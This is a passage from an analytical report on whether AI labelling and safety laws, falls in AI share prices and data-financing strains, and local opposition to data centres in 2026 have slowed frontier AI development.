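China's regulators enforce the labeling rules, mostly against accounts and apps. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that a campaign announced in February penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. In April the regulator acted against CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina under several laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). The apps received inquiries, warnings and orders to correct the problem, and China Daily's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) also mentions penalties for the individuals responsible. Dreamina was still operating when OCPL described it about two months later.

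The scale of the internet limits what such campaigns can achieve. OCPL cites one that removed 960,000 items of all kinds in two months, while Chinese users upload over 130 million videos a day. The rules also don't apply outside China. ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, leaves out the watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. China has more control over launches through its compulsory registration of AI services, which is separate from labelling.

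### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Businesses must also visibly label deepfakes, and must label AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has properly reviewed it (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). The rules apply to foreign companies too if people use the output in the EU.

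The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, weeks before the marking duty was due to start. The final dates for marking and detection are:

- **2 August 2026** for systems that reach the market on or after that day.
- **2 December 2026** for systems already on the market, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).
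- **2 February 2027** for making watermark detection work across companies, according to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*.

A violation can cost €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities do most of the enforcement, alongside the EU's AI Office. The December deadline passed only days ago, so it is too early to judge how strict they will be, but Sweden seems poorly prepared. Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026) reports that the Swedish regulator's mandate to check the marks expires on 31 December. The agency that replaces it has no instruction to supervise the AI Act.

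Article 50 of the Act requires marks that are reliable, interoperable, effective and robust, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025) found no method for text that met all four standards. Without the feasibility clause, no company could lawfully have launched a new text generator in the EU in August 2026. With it, developers can probably comply by using an imperfect watermark.

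### California's SB 942

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers images, video and audio but not text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI disclosure rules become operative* (2026) explains that the law applies to services with more than a million monthly users. These services must put a hidden disclosure in their output, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detector. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that legislators moved the law's start date from January to 2 August 2026.

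The State of California's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) lets the attorney general and local government lawyers sue for a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to the National Law Review. The Act also requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the disclosures. A business could lose access to a model this way, but the requirement does not restrict the developer's own release.

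### Who complies

Most image generators did not mark their output before these laws applied. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used systems in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (earlier titled *Missing the Mark*). They made at least two images with each system, usually one of a PhD student and one deepfake of Donald Trump at McDonald's, and searched the files for metadata, known watermarks and visible labels.

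| Type of system | Systems | With a machine-readable mark | With an automatic visible label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company runs its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Uses another company's model through an interface | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Runs on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Uses an undisclosed model under its own brand | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) | 4 (8%) |

Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images. Another five had visible labels that users could turn off or pay to remove. Counting those five would raise the 8% figure to 18%. The researchers may have missed watermarks that companies did not disclose, and they measured practice rather than compliance because the law did not yet apply.

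OpenAI, Google and xAI were among the companies that already marked their images. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies do so partly for their own benefit, such as keeping AI-generated images out of their training data. The new laws therefore required more change in image marking from small app makers than from frontier developers.

Invisible watermarks were less common than metadata. *AI Watermarking* (2026) lists only Google, Meta and Amazon as known users in September 2025, although Rijsbosch and colleagues had also found them in images from Stability AI's service.

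A 2026 test covered detectors rather than marks, so its results are not directly comparable. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that the publication and the human-rights group WITNESS checked 13 companies large enough to fall under California's law. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, apparently in breach of the law. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator.

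Compliance on text improved a lot before the December deadline. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for 19 models, including several from before August, though six of the older ones may lose the mark if a user changes certain settings. OpenAI switched on its watermark in November, according to Clubic's *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*, which cites Le Monde. Both companies restrict access to their text detectors, so most people who receive a suspicious text cannot check it.

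Open-weight models are harder to cover. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) points out that people who run a downloaded model control how it picks its words, so they can leave the watermark off.

### Whether labelling has held up a release

Labelling rules have changed frontier releases. Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to Europe. OpenAI watermarks text only for users in the EU, though businesses that use its API can opt in. Americans therefore get watermarked text from Claude because of a European law, but unwatermarked text from ChatGPT.

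A delay is much less likely. A text watermark is added as the model picks each word, so it does not require a new training run. Google had published a working method about two years before the deadline. Article 50 applies to products such as chatbots rather than to the models inside them. ChatGPT remained available in the EU while OpenAI prepared its watermark.

The best estimate is therefore that these rules cause no delay to training and almost none to releases. A company could have quietly postponed a launch by a few days to finish its watermark. GovAI's comparison of European and American release dates cannot rule this out, because it ends in May 2026. The best-documented delays are to the laws themselves, by seven months in California and by four months for existing services in the EU.

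Public alarm about the speed of AI had little to do with these rules. Officials in China and Europe wanted to prevent deception, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, before the alarm of 2026. Users protested against this safeguard when the watermark was added to Claude.

### Safety plans and incident reports

Other laws address the dangers of the models themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers perhaps five to eight developers, according to Joe Braidwood, who runs the company GLACIS. They must publish a safety framework and issue a transparency report before deploying or substantially changing a frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The law also protects whistleblowers.

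New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

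These duties require a developer to publish, report or admit an auditor, but not to wait for the state to approve a model. SB 53 comes closest to affecting a release date, because the developer must publish a transparency report before release. But the developer writes that report and can have it ready in time.

The fines are also tiny for a large developer. A first violation of the RAISE Act can cost up to $1 million. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the share is:

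$1 million ÷ $40 billion = 0.000025, or 0.0025%

The company earns that much in about 13 minutes. The equivalent for a person earning $60,000 a year would be $1.50. If a new model raised the company's revenue by 1%, it would bring in about $1.1 million more a day, so releasing it one day early would cover the fine.

| Law | Penalty for this company | Share of annual revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 50 | Up to $1.2 billion | 3% |
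| California, SB 942 | $1.8 million for one violation that lasts a year | about 0.005% |
| California, SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | 0.0025% |
| New York, RAISE Act | Up to $1 million for a first violation | 0.0025% |

Repeated violations would cost more, and a fine also brings bad publicity. But only the European penalty is large enough to change a big company's plans by itself, and it applies to missing labels and disclosures rather than to dangerous models.

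### Marks and reports as evidence

The best argument for these laws is that they produce evidence for someone with more power to use. A published safety framework is a definite promise, and if an incident report later shows that the company broke it, a prosecutor, auditor or private plaintiff can cite that promise. Marks could also help by linking a fake video or fraudulent letter to the system that made it. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) argues that a provider facing an EU audit will need to show that its marks are persistent, robust and open to independent verification.

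Text watermarks are weak evidence by this standard. Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays of about 400 tokens, of which a model wrote 100. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, the detector caught up to 59% of passages this long and wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones. At those rates, it would catch about 59 of the machine-written essays and wrongly flag nine of the other 900, so roughly one flag in eight would be false. Even a correct result proves only that the model processed the text, since a person may have written it and asked Claude to revise it. Anthropic's watermark also contains no information about the user.

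Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot verify AI companies' claims about the watermarks they have deployed, and that no accredited auditor exists to do so. Someone whose writing is wrongly attributed to a model must contest the result with the company that runs the detector.

Delbianco and colleagues propose a partial remedy based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a detector's thresholds using examples of known origin. It can guarantee a chosen error rate separately for human and machine text, even with few examples. But the guarantee holds only if new texts resemble the examples, and someone who rewrites a text to escape detection breaks that condition. The method would therefore be much more useful for auditing a company's ordinary output than for catching a careful fraudster.

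Even perfect watermarks would do little to slow frontier AI, because they show where content came from, not how dangerous a model is. Safety frameworks and incident reports are more relevant. METR could criticise Anthropic's February risk report because it had the company's reasoning to examine. But companies write their own frameworks and can make promises that are easy to keep. Illinois's audits are the most promising of these measures, since an outsider may find what a company left out. The audits do not begin until 2028, however, and at the current pace developers will have released several more generations of models by then.

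## Falls in AI share prices

Losing access to funding would hurt a frontier developer far more than the fines in state AI laws. OpenAI and Anthropic still spend more than they earn and depend on investors and lenders to cover the difference. If a fall in share prices made these investors and lenders stop providing money, it would become a binding constraint, whatever they thought about AI safety.

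### From share prices to computing power

A fall in a company's share price does not reduce the cash the company holds, and its shareholders bear the loss. The fall can slow AI only by changing how much companies can later raise or choose to spend.

Falls in share prices most directly affect equity, the money a company raises by selling shares. At a lower price, the company must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. In December 2026 OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after hoping for $1.4 trillion, according to dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*. If those valuations include the new money, OpenAI must sell 1.6% of itself instead of 1.43%. This is a minor loss for the existing owners and would hardly stop them from building a data centre. At a valuation of $100 billion, they would have to sell a fifth of the company to raise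 the same $20 billion, and might prefer to build less.

Lenders may also charge a company with weak shares more, or refuse to lend to it, because it has fewer ways to repay them. Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026) cites Morgan Stanley strategist Carolyn Campbell as saying that the best-rated data-centre bonds yielded under 5% at the start of 2026 and about 7% by November. For a $10 billion data centre built entirely with borrowed money, two extra percentage points add about $200 million a year in interest. Doubts about AI explain only part of that rise, because interest rates went up across the US economy in 2026.

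A weak market can also lead a company to postpone its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. Companies usually cancel orders last. A cloud company that cannot raise money buys fewer chips, so a laboratory that planned to rent them has less compute a year or more later.

Falls in share prices matter least to firms that fund their spending from profits. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, earn so much from advertising, software and cloud services that a fall in their shares need not change their budgets. In April 2026 Meta raised its planned capital expenditure for the year to as much as $145 billion, and its shares fell by more than 6%, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). Meta still raised the lower end of its planned spending range in July and again in October. Its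 chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes, so other investors could not overrule him.

By contrast, CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, needed outside money to grow. It had lost $863 million in the year before its listing in March 2025. NBC Los Angeles' *CoreWeave shares slump nearly 10% in second day of trading* reports that the company had hoped to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each. In a nervous market, it sold 37.5 million at $40 and raised $1.5 billion instead of about $2.5 billion.

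The two groups have become more alike. By spring 2026 Amazon's annual free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, had fallen to $1.2 billion, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion that year. If it wants to spend much more than that, it will have to earn more or borrow.

### The DeepSeek fall of January 2025

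On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to build. Investors reasoned that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% on 27 January, cutting its market value by $589 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* also reports that shares in Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%.

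The companies that bought the chips drew the opposite conclusion. If a given level of ability costs less, people may use much more of it, and a developer with the same budget can build something better. Microsoft and Meta had published spending plans earlier in January, and neither cut them after share prices fell. Alphabet and Amazon announced plans for large spending increases in early February.

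The table gives the plans in billions of dollars. The figures for 2026 come from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Company | Plan for 2025, soon after the fall | Plan for 2026, as of January 2026 | As of July 2026 | As of October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | about 100 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 75 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 60–65 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
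| Microsoft | 80 (year to June 2025) | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | about 320 | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. The 2025 total was about $90 billion more than they had planned just after the DeepSeek fall, so the best estimate of the delay from the fall is zero.

One possible exception came in March 2025, when Microsoft backed out of new data-centre projects in the US and Europe. The Daily Upside's *CoreWeave’s First Day of Trading Highlights Fizzling AI Enthusiasm* mentions this alongside the arrival of smaller, more efficient models, but does not show that either those models or the share fall caused Microsoft to withdraw. Microsoft's total spending continued to rise regardless.

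Public alarm played no visible part in the January 2025 fall in AI share prices. The investors who sold feared that AI was getting too cheap for Nvidia to profit from, not that it was moving too fast.

### The sell-offs of late 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 investors worried that AI was a bubble. By late that month Nvidia's shares had lost 11%, AMD's 20% and Oracle's 23%, according to Mint's *S&P 500 is on track for its worst November performance since 2008* (2025). Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investor and one of OpenAI's biggest backers, were 36% below their recent peak. Two months later the four big spenders announced plans to spend over 50% more in 2026 than they had in 2025.

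The sell-off of November 2026 was harder to dismiss. It began with doubts about whether AI spending would pay off and became much worse when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November. The Straits Times' *Nvidia market value sinks below US$4 trillion after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reported that the company lost as much as $601 billion in market value that morning. A loss that size at the close would have been a record, but the shares recovered to close only 4.3% down, according to The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Slips To 13th Position On Forbes Rich List*.

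The wider market had its worst day on 20 November, when Nvidia fell by 14%, an index of chip companies by 10.7% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 3.7%. The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* attributes the selling to high share prices, heavy spending, the Nvidia scandal and midterm victories for candidates who wanted fewer data centres. Public alarm may therefore have been one of several causes this time.

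Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and its shares rose by 31%. They fell again on 4 December, by 7.8%, after a report that the company would file its quarterly accounts late. Oracle's shares fell 9.5% the same day on news that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. The chip index was still 32% higher than at the start of the year, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

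It is too early to say whether this sell-off reduced investment, because the four companies last updated their plans in October and will probably not update them again until early 2027. In the third quarter, before the sell-off, they spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

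### Deals that ran short of money

The clearest effects so far are on companies that borrow to build data centres. In October 2026 Bloomberg interviewed more than 30 bankers, fund managers and private-equity executives, who all said that money for data centres had become much harder to find than a few months earlier. Bloomberg counted at least 18 financings with double-digit interest rates, according to Infobae. The cloud company Volta was paying more than 11% on a $5 billion loan. The head of the investment firm Ares said the firm would not lend against chips because he could not judge how quickly they lose value.

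Higher costs are not the same as cancelled projects, and most of the well-known failures turn out to be something milder:

- **Michigan, $10 billion.** In December 2025 Oracle's main backer declined to finance a one-gigawatt data centre there over concerns about Oracle's debt, according to Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* (2025). Oracle replied that its developer had simply chosen another investor.
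- **QTS, $800 million.** In November 2026 this data-centre company, which belongs to the investment firm Blackstone, could not find enough buyers for its debt at the price it wanted and settled for about $300 million. But it had meant to use the money to replace an existing bank loan, so the loan stays in place and no building work stops, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026).
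- **Lancaster, Pennsylvania, $4 billion.** The investment firm Blue Owl struggled to find other lenders to share the financing of a data centre for CoreWeave.
- **Jupiter, New Mexico.** Oracle warned in September 2026 that this campus for OpenAI would be about a year late. The cause was a delay in getting power to the site.

At Jupiter, delay on the ground made lenders nervous, a reversal of the usual order, in which financing trouble delays construction. Reuters' *Analysis-Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say* describes bankers asking harder questions about other projects afterwards. In the same week, SB Energy, a SoftBank company developing a campus for OpenAI in Ohio, postponed its stock market listing. If that leaves the campus short of money, OpenAI will have lost compute because of a weak market, but there is no sign yet that construction has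 slowed.

Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026) reports that at least 47 large American data-centre projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused in 2026. The figure covers every cause, including local opposition, so it does not show how many projects lacked money.

A developer who is refused a loan can go to another lender and offer better terms, so it takes many refusals to stop a project. That makes credit a looser constraint than a court order. It can still slow frontier AI if enough lenders leave at once, but because data centres take so long to build, loans that fall through in late 2026 would mostly reduce the compute available from 2028 onwards.

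### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, aiming to go public in the second half of the year. Later that month the New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards 2027. Its advisers were worried about volatile technology shares and about SpaceX, whose stock had fallen soon after a record listing. They told Altman he could wait for a valuation of $1 trillion or list sooner for less. Altman called any valuation below $1 trillion a "nonstarter", according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026). OpenAI's last private valuation was $730 billion.

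In a September interview, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Altman gave safety as the reason instead (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). At the end of the month he added that OpenAI would not hurry to list until it could "make confident safety decisions".

The June explanation of the original decision is more convincing. It came from people inside the discussions rather than from a public statement, and it is less flattering to Altman. Techzine also relays a report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already told employees in June that 2027 was the target year. Safety fears in September cannot have caused a decision that the company had largely made by then. They may have kept the company from changing its mind, and a listed company would have had to answer to shareholders if it paused work for safety.

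The postponement of OpenAI's IPO did not visibly slow any stage of its development. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September, and it can still raise money from technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds. But it lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027?* (2026). The investor Sarah Kunst told Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) that the stock market has more money than the richest private investors combined. By December OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, about 20% below its target, so waiting to list may prove expensive.

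### Anthropic's listing in a falling market

Anthropic depends just as heavily on outside money. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and promised to spend more than $70 billion on computing over the following 12 months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion. If investors had refused to buy its shares in November, Anthropic would have had to find the money elsewhere or cut back.

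Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly during the sell-off. According to Anthropic (2026), the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The price was above the $70 to $78 that the company had suggested a week earlier. The banks that ran the sale then used an option to buy more shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and its existing shareholders received the rest. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

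The shares then moved wildly:

- **19 November:** they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17.
- **20 November:** they fell by 8.5% to $88.91.
- **24 November:** they dropped below the offer price, to as little as $79.42, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*.
- **4 December:** they closed at a record $126.00, 52% above the offer price, on a day when most AI shares fell. The figure comes from *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026).

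The fall in price did not affect the money Anthropic had already raised, because the sale closed on 20 November. People who bought at $111 lost money over the next few days, but the company kept its $117.6 billion, less fees. That would cover its computing commitments, at $70 billion a year, for about 20 months even if it earned nothing. A longer fall would have hurt its next share sale and perhaps made it harder to recruit staff who receive part of their pay in stock.

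In The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*, Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the brokerage StoneX, pointed to a less direct risk, that Anthropic will develop more slowly if companies build fewer data centres. This is plausible even if Anthropic has plenty of cash, because it rents much of its compute from companies that may have less. But for now, a weak market seems more likely to move compute from one laboratory to another than to slow the field. In the same few weeks, Anthropic raised almost six times as much as OpenAI was seeking.

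### When a downturn does bind

A downturn in the American telecoms industry after 2000 stopped a lot of construction. In the late 1990s new companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. The Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000 and lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002. Companies that had relied on selling new shares and risky bonds could no longer sell either.

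Lucent and other equipment makers made the telecoms collapse worse by lending customers the money to buy their products. One customer, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused it another loan. Global Crossing failed in January 2002 and WorldCom that July. American telecoms companies roughly halved their annual investment between 2000 and 2003.

The old telephone companies also cut their spending, even though they still had a steady income from customers, because they could see that existing cables would take years to fill. Profits protect a company when credit is scarce, but they don't give it a reason to build unneeded capacity.

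That is the main difference from AI in 2026, when chips were scarce. Anthropic took a $5 billion charge in the third quarter because demand was so high that it had to buy computing hardware at inflated prices, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*. While customers compete for capacity, an investor with money will probably finish a data centre that a bankrupt developer leaves incomplete.

But some similarities are uncomfortable. Chip suppliers are once again financing their customers, as the $26 billion private sale shows. Anthropic has also committed to buying about $895 billion of computing, roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can meet those commitments if sales keep growing quickly, but it will still owe the money if they stall, as OpenAI's did in the autumn.

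The telecoms collapse is also a reason not to judge November 2026 too soon. Telecoms investment set a record in 2000, even though the shares began to fall that year, and the steep cuts came later. With a similar lag, any cuts in AI spending would come in 2027 or 2028.

Even then, frontier progress might slow less than investment. Cheap fibre from bankrupt companies later helped internet businesses grow, and cheap second-hand chips could do the same for the surviving laboratories. But the benefit would not last as long, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, while fibre lasts for decades.

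## Local opposition to data centres

Only one local government can approve a data centre on a given piece of land. If it votes no, the developer cannot build there, however well funded the project is, whereas a developer who is refused a loan can apply to another bank.

### How opposition becomes law

A large data centre usually needs several approvals, and residents can fight each of them.

1. Zoning rules decide what an owner may build on a piece of land. If the rules don't allow a data centre, the developer asks the city or county to change them. Officials hold a public hearing, and the elected council votes.
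2. The developer applies for permits to build, to use water and, if the site will burn gas for its own power, to release exhaust into the air.
3. The electricity utility agrees to connect the site to the grid. State regulators often decide who pays for the new power lines.

A government can pass a *moratorium*, a temporary ban on new permits or construction, to give itself time to write permanent rules. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists moratoriums of six months in Harpersville, Alabama, 18 months in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and more than five years in Independence County, Arkansas. All three places acted before any developer had proposed a specific project. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in a neighbouring city.

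States can do the same on a larger scale. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year, according to S&P Global (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that Maine had come within one House vote of a statewide ban earlier in the year.

If officials side with the developer, residents in many places can gather signatures to put the question on the ballot, and they can sometimes remove the officials too. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres by two to one and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta project a year earlier. For officials elsewhere, the recalls are probably a stronger warning than the ban.

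Most of the projects that opponents stop are legally refused. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites figures from the tracking firm Relae showing that community opposition stopped 16 American projects in the third quarter of 2026. Local governments formally denied seven of them, zoning bans ended another four, and developers withdrew the other five. Developers sometimes withdraw large projects too. In July, QTS, a Blackstone company, abandoned a 2,100-acre project near a Civil War battlefield in Virginia after protests and legal challenges.

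More than 500 jurisdictions had passed bans or moratoriums before the November elections, according to Truthout (2026). In October, the Financial Times reported that over 1,000 communities had restrictions on AI infrastructure, according to Heatmap's *America's AI Boom Is Coming Apart* (2026). The second figure probably includes milder rules, such as limits on noise.

### The November 2026 votes

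On 3 November, voters in at least ten states decided local measures on data centres, and the industry lost almost all of them. The commonly cited figure, 40 losses out of 41, comes from a tally by Ballotpedia and CNBC reported by The Free Press Journal.

Other counts are slightly higher. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites a tracking website that lists 45 measures. WOWO reports that the Ohio Capital Journal found 47, of which 44 had gone against data centres, one had gone in favour and two were still uncounted. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) also gives 44 restrictive measures, citing the firm Rosebud Consulting. Most reports count ten states, while Truthout counts 13.

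Part of the difference comes from what counts as one measure. Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four separate rezonings, which would explain why the state had 21 measures in only 18 communities. Some lists also include related questions, such as a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage.

WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists the state's results as unofficial until county election boards confirm them. Certification is unlikely to reverse many results because the margins were wide. Eleven of the Ohio measures were outright bans, and they passed with about 73% of the vote on average, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*.

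The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there rejected a requirement that the local government hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects. They were not voting on whether to approve a data centre.

The measures differ a lot in strength. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Others only add a step to the approval process. Few of the measures seem to affect sites already under way. WVXU expects Ohio projects that have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned.

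A statewide ban in Ohio would matter more. The group Conserve Ohio wants voters to amend the state constitution in 2027 to prohibit data centres above 25 megawatts. That limit would cover most sites built for AI, since many of their developers want to exceed it (MultiState, 2026). But the group had only about 150,000 signatures in mid-November, and high turnout had raised the number it needs to about 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

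### How much data centres mattered to voters

In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. AI and data centres were an important factor in the vote for Congress for 56%, with 23% calling them "crucial" and 33% "major". *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. A pre-election poll in Wisconsin similarly found strong opposition to data centres but more concern about the cost of living and immigration.

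This makes it hard to say how many seats data centres decided. Democrats campaigned against data centres in Ohio, Georgia and Texas and won all three, but they also won in many other places. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the election was a referendum on President Trump and the economy, and that calling it a data-centre election was "wish-casting". Kovacevich's group is friendly to the industry, but the ranking of voters' concerns supports him. The local measures are much better evidence, because voters were answering only one question.

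Texas is the clearest example of public opposition leading to a state decision. In 2025 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called the state the "epicenter of AI development". By early August 2026 he had paused new grid connections for data centres, ordered an audit of projects and said the state would stop issuing permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down the automatic system that issued them.

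Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only", promised a real moratorium, and won. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs an AI safety group, thought Abbott might have done better by acting earlier, but doubted it would have saved him. Hinojosa has not taken office yet, so nobody knows how strict her moratorium will be. A strict one would affect roughly a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, according to an estimate from GLJ Research.

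### What opponents object to

Most opponents of data centres do not give AI itself as their reason. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities (Talking Points Memo, 2026). When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry.

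But people may not always name their deepest reason. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may talk about water at a council hearing because the council can do something about water. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed data centres nearby, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. A poll from December 2025 found that Americans would rather live near a prison or a nuclear power plant than near a data centre. Noise and water use alone do not easily explain that preference.

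The CBS result does not show which opinion came first. A family that blames a data centre for its electricity bill may come to dislike AI for that reason. The effect of data centres on bills is disputed. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites a study in which states with many data centres often had smaller electricity price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. More recently, data centres contributed up to a quarter of a 76% jump in wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states.

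If the main objections are local, companies can reduce some of the opposition through concessions that don't slow AI. In a September poll by the advocacy group GoodPower, a binding promise to protect local electricity rates raised support for a data centre by as much as 14 points. A majority in most places would still oppose the data centre, but a smaller shift can change the result of a council vote. Better cooling and quieter generators might win over others. None of these concessions would satisfy the 13% who distrust AI.

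Public alarm caused the bans, but residents were mostly alarmed about living near a data centre. They might also oppose a chemical plant, and many would be content if the company trained its next model in another state.

### Capacity lost and capacity built

Trackers' figures differ even more for cancelled projects than for ballot measures. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports the highest total. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter.

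| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September | Cancelled after local opposition | about 100 | $260 billion |

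Heatmap's number of projects is approximate because its published count of at least 107 runs to mid-October. About half of its $260 billion total fell in the third quarter, twice Relae's figure for the same months. Heatmap considers even this total too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their budgets. The total also leaves out some projects that state moratoriums have stalled.

The computing power lost depends on the cancelled projects' gigawatts rather than their dollar value. One gigawatt is about a tenth of New York City's peak demand. Heatmap counted 25 projects cancelled in 2025, totalling at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Nearly six gigawatts of large data centres opened worldwide that year, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Most of the cancelled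 projects would have opened in later years, when much more capacity is due, so the loss is proportionally smaller than these two figures suggest.

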